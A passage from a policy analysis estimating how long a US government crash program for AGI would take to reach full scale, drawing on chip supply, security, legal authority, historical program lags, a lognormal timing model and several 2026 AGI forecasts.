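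Merging the leading developers would gain a little less than the year or more that Berg and Ho estimated. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together used roughly 35 to 45 percent. A merger of all five would therefore have had three to three and a half times OpenAI's computing power, equal to nine to eleven months of growth at fourfold a year. To gain the full year or more, the government would also have to take chips from cloud companies and their customers.

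These chips are also not interchangeable. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and engineers have to adapt their software to each kind. Counting them all in H100-equivalents makes the combined supply look easier to use than it would be.

A takeover has a clear advantage over construction if the trigger is a war over Taiwan, because the chips are already in the country. Harris and Harris report that the Taiwanese company TSMC could etch millions of AI chips a year at its Arizona factory, but that almost all the capacity for packaging, the step that joins chips to their memory, is in Taiwan. A packaging plant in Arizona is due in 2028, with about a tenth of the packaging capacity TSMC plans to have by then. Until it opens, a blockade would stop most new supply.

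### Security

Harris and Harris want the government to start building secure AI facilities immediately, so their account is not neutral. They also rely on unnamed interviewees and black out many passages, so their evidence is hard to check. But they interviewed more than a hundred specialists, and few others have published lead times for this part of a project.

RAND published a five-level security scale in 2024. Security Level 4 is meant to stop most ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers, and Security Level 5 is meant to stop their highest-priority operations. One expert who works with the leading AI companies said Level 4 would take at least 18 to 24 months and a massive investment. He thought Level 5 would almost certainly require new data centers, and several other specialists agreed. Builders have to plan cable separation and shielding against electronic eavesdropping before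 construction starts. The chips would also need new designs, and many other components now come from China.

If Level 5 does require new buildings, a takeover would save no time on the most sensitive work. The project would have to design a site, find trusted suppliers and then wait at least as long as a commercial builder does, so two years looks optimistic. It could use existing sites in the meantime and accept the risk of theft, which is more serious than it was for the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium after stealing the design of the bomb, but a thief who copied a trained model would need only the chips to run it.

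Sabotage may be easier to prevent. A former special forces operator who toured a $2 billion data center with Harris and Harris thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable it. The center's head of security expected repairs to take six months to a year. But cheap additions to the building would block the simplest versions of the attack.

### People who would have to be cleared

A senior researcher at one leading company told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at such companies were born abroad, and that many were Chinese citizens. Intelligence professionals told them that the ordinary process for a Top Secret clearance was too slow and ignored useful information. Harris and Harris suggest faster checks by private firms and wider use of the program that lets national laboratories employ foreigners, but they do not say how long either would take.

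Waiting for every security clearance would delay the project, and dismissing everyone it could not clear would lose it many of the people it needs. When Vannevar Bush kept foreign-born scientists off the uranium committee in 1940, a member could still consult them informally. An AI project could less easily allow such conversations, because one expert can explain some of the most valuable training methods to another in ten minutes, according to researchers who spoke to Harris and Harris.

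Nobody has published a good estimate of how long it would take to merge rival AI teams. The teams have their own software, habits and research plans, and some of their staff chose one company because they disliked how another was run. Training a very large model is hard even within one company. Berg and Ho note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected. The government could avoid a merger by funding the teams separately, as Operation Warp Speed did with its six vaccine companies. This would keep the benefits of parallel work but give up much of the year that Berg and Ho expect a project to gain by pooling all the chips.

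### Legal authority

How long it takes to get legal authority depends on whether the companies agree. If they do, the government can sign contracts and let work start before the terms are final, as the sponsors of the Radiation Laboratory did. If they refuse, the Defense Production Act does not plainly allow a president to merge rival companies or take over their staff. In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

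A new law would settle the matter more securely, but Congress has taken from four months (Apollo) to 80 months (synthetic fuels) to fund earlier programs.

Environmental reviews and lawsuits can delay new construction. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, and state officials told Harris and Harris that environmental litigation was a huge bottleneck for power and data centers. Harris and Harris want the president to exempt secure AI sites from the reviews, though a White House official warned them that such exemptions can be hard to defend in court. The government could avoid most environmental suits by taking over a finished data center, but the owner could sue.

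| Part | Fast case | Slow case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Almost no wait to rent a few thousand, 6 months to buy tens of thousands | 4–5 years if new factories are needed |
| Large data center | 4 months (Colossus), usually 1–2 years | 3.6 years |
| Large gas power plant | Just over 2 years | 5–7 years |
| Security | 18–24 months for Level 4 | 2 years or more for Level 5, with new sites |
| Clearances and merged teams | No public estimate | No public estimate |
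| Legal authority | Days, by order or agreement | 80 months (synthetic fuels) |

### Whether money would buy progress

Even a project with all of these things could fail if the science is not ready. Levin and Maas use the term "runway" for the period in which a crash effort can work. It begins when researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and can divide the remaining work into problems that many teams can tackle at once. They point out that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to spend it on.

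In 2020 they thought AI was most likely still short of the runway. But it might already be on the runway, if enlarging existing systems was enough to reach AGI. Or there might never be a runway, if AGI depended on one last discovery that was hard to predict and cheap to use.

They suggest six signs that a runway has begun:

- an agreed list of smaller problems whose solutions would add up to AGI
- a known relation between resources and results
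- progress that depends more on equipment than on rare talent
- several approaches to try at the same time
- quick feedback from tests
- companies and governments that behave as if AGI is within reach

The dependence on equipment is the clearest of these in 2026. Larger training runs have also produced better models fairly predictably, although nobody has shown that this will continue up to AGI. Company behavior has changed even more. Levin and Maas noted that no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, and took this as evidence against a runway. OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. But some of that spending reflects demand for existing products. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year, and a company growing that fast would buy chips whatever it believed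 about AGI.

The other signs are weaker. Researchers can test many ideas quickly on small models, but the largest runs take months. The leading companies can work in parallel, but they use similar methods and might all meet the same obstacle, just as vaccines of one type tend to fail together. There is still no agreed list of what remains to be solved. AI in 2026 passes the test for building more capable systems, because companies can plainly make good use of a great deal of money for that purpose, but it does not yet pass for AGI, because nobody can say with confidence which problems the money would have to solve.

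The idea of a government sprint has also become harder to apply because private companies are already far along the runway, if there is one. Levin and Maas had in mind a program with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which only a rich state could afford. Ten times OpenAI's computing budget would be $500 billion a year, which is twice Apollo's peak share of GDP. A hundred times would be about a sixth of the American economy.

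Public money would matter more if private investment stalled. If the leading developers keep growing faster than the industry, Epoch AI expects them to use up the available share of the world's chips within a few years. Sustaining fourfold annual growth after that would require the industry to more than double its investment each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. An Apollo-sized budget would cover about a quarter of the first additional $1 trillion.

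## Whether a program could be ready before AGI

A national AI project would be ready in time only if the trigger came early enough for the government to launch the project and scale it up before AGI. The six historical programs with a known full-scale date took a median of 35 months from trigger to full scale. At that pace, a project triggered less than 35 months before AGI would still be growing when AGI arrived. How likely that is depends on when AGI will arrive, which forecasters disagree about by more than twenty years.

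### What the forecasters mean

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts several milestones on the way to AGI. The first is an automated coder, which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is not AGI, because a company that has one could still need people to decide which experiments to run.

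The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as AI that can match the best human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work. Since August 2026, the project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

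In August, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now expected it in 2027. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an independent research organization that had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal work. METR's main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. Even the most aggressive version of the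 AI Futures model had given less than a 4 percent chance to AI speeding up progress this much by November.

The November forecast is uncertain. Lifland and his colleagues published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors. Their methods give dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check the finding that matters most to any extrapolation. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

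Other forecasts are much later. In July 2026, the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was October 2032. That question also requires the system to be able to do some robotic tasks, such as assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May, and their median was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's definition, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, was AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October without saying what would count.

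Forecasters who expect slower progress have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Both forecasts of later dates were also made before METR's report. But people who misjudged 18 months of progress may still be right that AI will need many years to do nearly all office work at a reasonable price.

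### The calculation

Most lags are fairly short and a few are very long, so a lognormal distribution suits them. This means that the logarithms of the lags follow a bell curve. If a program follows the trigger at all, the chance that it reaches full scale within *w* months is

P(full scale within *w*) = Φ((ln *w* − ln *m*) / *s*)

where *m* is the median total lag, *s* measures the spread, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Take *m* as 35 months and *s* as 0.7, which implies that about two thirds of programs need between 17 and 70 months. For a window of 24 months, the term in brackets is (3.18 − 3.56) / 0.7, or −0.54. About 29 percent of a bell curve lies below that value, so the chance is 29 percent.

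The spread of 0.7 is a judgment. It is wider than the spread of about 0.46 in the six dated cases because all six succeeded and none of them was among the slowest launches.

The result must still be multiplied by *p*, the unknown share of shocks that ever produce a program. The same formula works for the launch lag alone, with a median of 6 months and a spread of 1.6, the figure that fits the fourteen historical launches.

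| Months from trigger to AGI | Full scale, *p* = 100% | Full scale, *p* = 50% | Full scale, *p* = 10% | Funded program, *p* = 100% | Funded program, *p* = 50% | Funded program, *p* = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 6% | 3% | 1% | 67% | 33% | 7% |
| 24 | 29% | 15% | 3% | 81% | 40% | 8% |
| 48 | 67% | 34% | 7% | 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 96 | 93% | 46% | 9% | 96% | 48% | 10% |

With a year's notice, a government that was ever going to fund a program would probably have done so by the time AGI arrived, but the program would almost certainly not be at full scale. With eight years' notice, the lags hardly matter, and whether a program would be ready depends almost entirely on *p*.

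A cruder method that doesn't assume a bell curve gives similar results. Pairing each of the fourteen launch lags with each of the six scale-up lags produces 84 hypothetical programs. None reaches full scale within 12 months, 21 percent do within 24, 61 percent within 48 and 95 percent within 96.

The choice of trigger affects the estimates more than the choice of method. With the earliest defensible triggers, the median launch lag is 22 months and the total is about 50 months. The chance of reaching full scale within 24 months falls from 29 to 15 percent, and the chance within 48 months falls from 67 to 48 percent.

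The next table applies the formula to the three forecasts, assuming that the trigger comes in December 2026 and that a program is certain to follow.

| Forecast of AGI | Central date | Months after December 2026 | Chance of full scale first | Latest trigger for an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | About the end of 2027 | 12 | 6% | January 2025 |
| Metaculus | October 2032 | 70 | 84% | November 2029 |
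| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 2050 | About 282 | Over 99% | Mid-2047 |

If the shortest forecast is right, the trigger should have come nearly two years ago for a program to have an even chance of being ready. An even chance is also a low standard for something this important. For a 90 percent chance, the trigger would have to come about 86 months before AGI, which is August 2025 if the Metaculus date is right.

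The table treats each forecast as a fixed date, although the forecasters are very unsure. If the time to AGI is also lognormal, with a median of *M* months and a spread of *a*, and is independent of the lag, the chance becomes

Φ((ln *M* − ln *m*) / √(*s*² + *a*²))

Setting *a* to 0.9, an illustrative value, lowers the chance that a program would be ready before AGI from 84 to 73 percent under the Metaculus forecast, because AGI might come much sooner than the median date. Under the shortest forecast, the chance rises from 6 to 17 percent because AGI might come later than the median date.

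Depending on its purpose, a program may also need to be ready earlier than AGI, or may not need to reach full scale at all. Once AI does most AI research, the remaining steps could follow quickly, so a project meant to control them might have to be ready for the superhuman researcher, which comes before AGI. A government that only wanted to supervise the leading companies could do so with a few hundred staff and legal authority, so the columns for a funded program are a better guide for that purpose.

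### Reasons to expect a faster program

The best reason to think a program could be ready before AGI is that most of the computing power already exists. If the launch still took six months but taking over private data centers and merging their teams took only a year, the total would be 18 months, and the chance of reaching full scale within 12 months would rise from 6 to 28 percent. This assumes the project could operate with weak security at first, since strong security would probably take 18 to 24 months by itself.

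Emergency powers could also speed up supplies, as they did for vaccines, but a president who used them to seize a company could lose in court, as Truman did.

Officials, too, could use AI to draft contracts, check designs and search for suppliers much faster than people can. According to METR findings reported by The Indian Express, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's overall progress had only roughly doubled. The estimates come from informal polls and may be too high, but faster individuals still have to wait for experiments and computing time. Officials would have to wait for courts, legislators and builders, so they would probably gain less than Anthropic has.

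AI that helps officials would also help the companies reach AGI sooner. The formula depends only on the ratio of *w* to *m*, so if AI halved both the lag and the time left, the government's chance of being ready would not change.

### Reasons to expect a slower one

AI may improve too gradually for any one event to alarm the people who control budgets. The shocks of 2026 are evidence against this, because the White House reacted to two of them within three months. But it was reacting to models breaking into computers, a danger anyone could understand. The acceleration that METR described was largely visible in models that Anthropic had not released, so officials who watched only public products would have learned of it late. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would reduce that delay, if officials believed their reports.

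Political resistance is another obstacle. Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute analyst who criticized the secret review of models, argues against state control in general in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks every major technology brings calls for it. The Trump administration shares much of this dislike of regulation and refuses to slow companies down, but it might still pay for a project meant to help them win a race. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

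The companies could object too. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* describes a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the podcast host Kevin Roose feared was an early rehearsal for nationalization. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory." Companies also resisted the first contracts of Vannevar Bush's research committee in 1940, until it offered better terms on patents, which suggests that reluctant firms delay a program but do not necessarily stop it. But the 1940 firms had a war approaching and much less to lose, whereas an AI company asked to merge with its rivals would be giving up its whole business.

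### Is a government project coming?

The best-known prediction of a government crash program for AGI comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In *IV. The Project* (2024), he wrote that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to become frightened around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after AI hacked critical systems. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

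He bases this partly on March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring COVID-19 to shutting down within weeks, and Congress approved funding worth more than 10 percent of GDP. This shows how suddenly a government can change policy. But closing businesses and sending out money require no new industry, while the vaccine program took about a year from its first awards to reach full scale.

Part of his forecast has held up. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies and officials became alarmed. But the officials responded with voluntary agreements and a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force. It will not serve as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

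Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and the historical launches give a rough idea of the chance that he will be right. Suppose that the April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview was the shock, and that half of such shocks lead to a program. Eight of the fourteen historical programs started within eight months. About that much time has now passed, and no AI program is publicly known, which lowers the chance that one will ever follow from 50 percent to 30. Three of the six slower programs started within 32 months, which in this case would be December 2028, so the chance of a launch by then is about 15 percent. It would be 20 percent if the anthrax vaccine program, which took 33 months, had started a month earlier, and about 2 percent if only one shock in ten leads to a program. After a new and worse shock, the count of months would start again, and Aschenbrenner expects several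 such shocks.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes on economics, accepts that AGI may come soon and matter greatly to armies, but he doesn't think a government project has to follow. He points out that every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet no government needed a Manhattan Project for it. Governments usually buy from an open industry and keep only the last few steps of a weapon secret. He thinks nuclear weapons are the exception, and that AGI will resemble them only if a trained model is a weapon as soon as it leaves the data center. If it has to be combined with other tools and secret information before it is useful to an army, officials can guard those and leave the rest of the industry alone. Gibbons (2026) also thinks, in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

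The events of 2026 support both sides. A model that can find and exploit security flaws with little help is closer to a finished weapon than electricity is. But the White House asked for early access to such models and did not try to own them, as Tabarrok would expect. His argument is weaker on theft, because a thief could run a copied model on any suitable chips.

A third possibility is that the state gains control gradually, without ever launching a program. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks that most democracies are unlikely to seize their AI companies, but that a softer form of nationalization has already begun through government shareholdings, subsidies, purchasing and export controls. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the American government a 5 percent stake. India's government subsidizes computing for domestic firms and may take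 a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI.

Public stakes in AI companies have support from both left and right. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to hold 50 percent of the big AI companies, and President Trump said there was "something very interesting" about public stakes, as Dolan recounts in *Automatic for the people?*. The government already owns a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. A stake can bring a share of the profits without control of the company, and Kalash himself suggests small stakes without votes. A 50 percent stake with votes, however, could give the state control of AGI without any event that would count as a funded program. The timing model would then show no launch, even though the government had gained the control it wanted.

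Others expect AI to move too fast for a crash program to be ready in time. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, the superhuman coder, the superhuman researcher and superintelligence follow one another within months. Lifland and his colleagues now think AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of that scenario. They recommend a pause or slowdown by companies, followed by an international agreement, rather than a government sprint, because they think nobody yet knows how to make a superhuman researcher safe.

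### If time is short

If AGI were a year or less away, a government would have to work with what it already had. The United States has the Energy Department's laboratories and its contracts with AI companies, the voluntary review of new models, the Defense Production Act and whatever plan Clayton's task force has written. Britain has staff who already test frontier models. Officials could expand such bodies within weeks, as Stalin expanded Kurchatov's laboratory, but in that year they could mostly supervise or restrict work that others were doing.

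Unlike construction, restrictions can also delay AGI. The forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down. If a government could delay AGI by a year, a 12-month window would double. The next table compares this delay with ways of shortening the lag. The 18-month total again represents a fast takeover of existing data centers.

| What changes | Median lag | Months available | Chance of full scale before AGI |
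| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35 | 12 | 6% |
| The program has money before the trigger | 28 | 12 | 11% |
| The government takes over existing capacity | 18 | 12 | 28% |
| AGI comes a year later | 35 | 24 | 29% |
| Early money and a year's delay | 28 | 24 | 41% |
| A takeover and a year's delay | 18 | 24 | 66% |

Having the money ready does little by itself when time is short, because scaling up takes far longer than launching. With 48 months available, it would raise the chance of the program being ready before AGI from 67 to 78 percent. Delaying AGI by a year would help about as much as a fast takeover, but it would be hard to arrange because the delay would have to cover every leading company and probably China, and companies could lose a lot of money.

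### Preparing before the trigger

Aschenbrenner thinks an early start would matter a great deal even if a project is inevitable, because the government would need a couple of years to improve security, brief its senior officials and build a merged laboratory that worked. He expects that if it stepped in at the very end, spies would already have stolen the models. Published estimates of how long it would take to improve security support his timeline.

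Officials could shorten the launch at little expense by agreeing contract terms with the companies in advance, clearing a list of outside experts, deciding who would be in charge, and asking Congress for emergency authority before they needed it. Shortening the scale-up costs more, because it means building secure sites, ordering power equipment and hiring staff who may have nothing urgent to do for years. Britain accepted that kind of expense when it ordered the rest of its radar chain in 1937, but it knew what a radar station was for. An AI site designed in 2026 might be poorly suited to the chips and methods of 2030.

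Preparation could also provoke the race it was meant to guard against. A foreign intelligence service that sees a guarded data center and a list of cleared scientists cannot easily tell whether a crash program has already begun. In August the AI Futures Project thought it would probably have heard if the Chinese government had merged the country's AI companies and made computing a top priority. Visible American preparations could give China a reason to take those steps. Hiding the preparations might be worse, since rivals who discovered a secret site would probably assume it was part of a sprint to AGI.

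A standby organization would also make a mistaken launch more likely. Its staff would have a plan, a budget and an interest in using them, and a false report about a rival might prompt them to launch. Aschenbrenner, who favors a government project, is not confident that the government would run it competently, and he says hardly anyone has worked out what its chain of command should be.

Better security at the companies carries less of this risk than a standby laboratory. It protects the models whether or not the state takes them over, and it makes theft by a rival harder without adding to America's computing power. Trained inspectors and a tested way of ordering a pause have similar advantages. Unlike a half-built laboratory, they would also be useful if AGI came in 2027.
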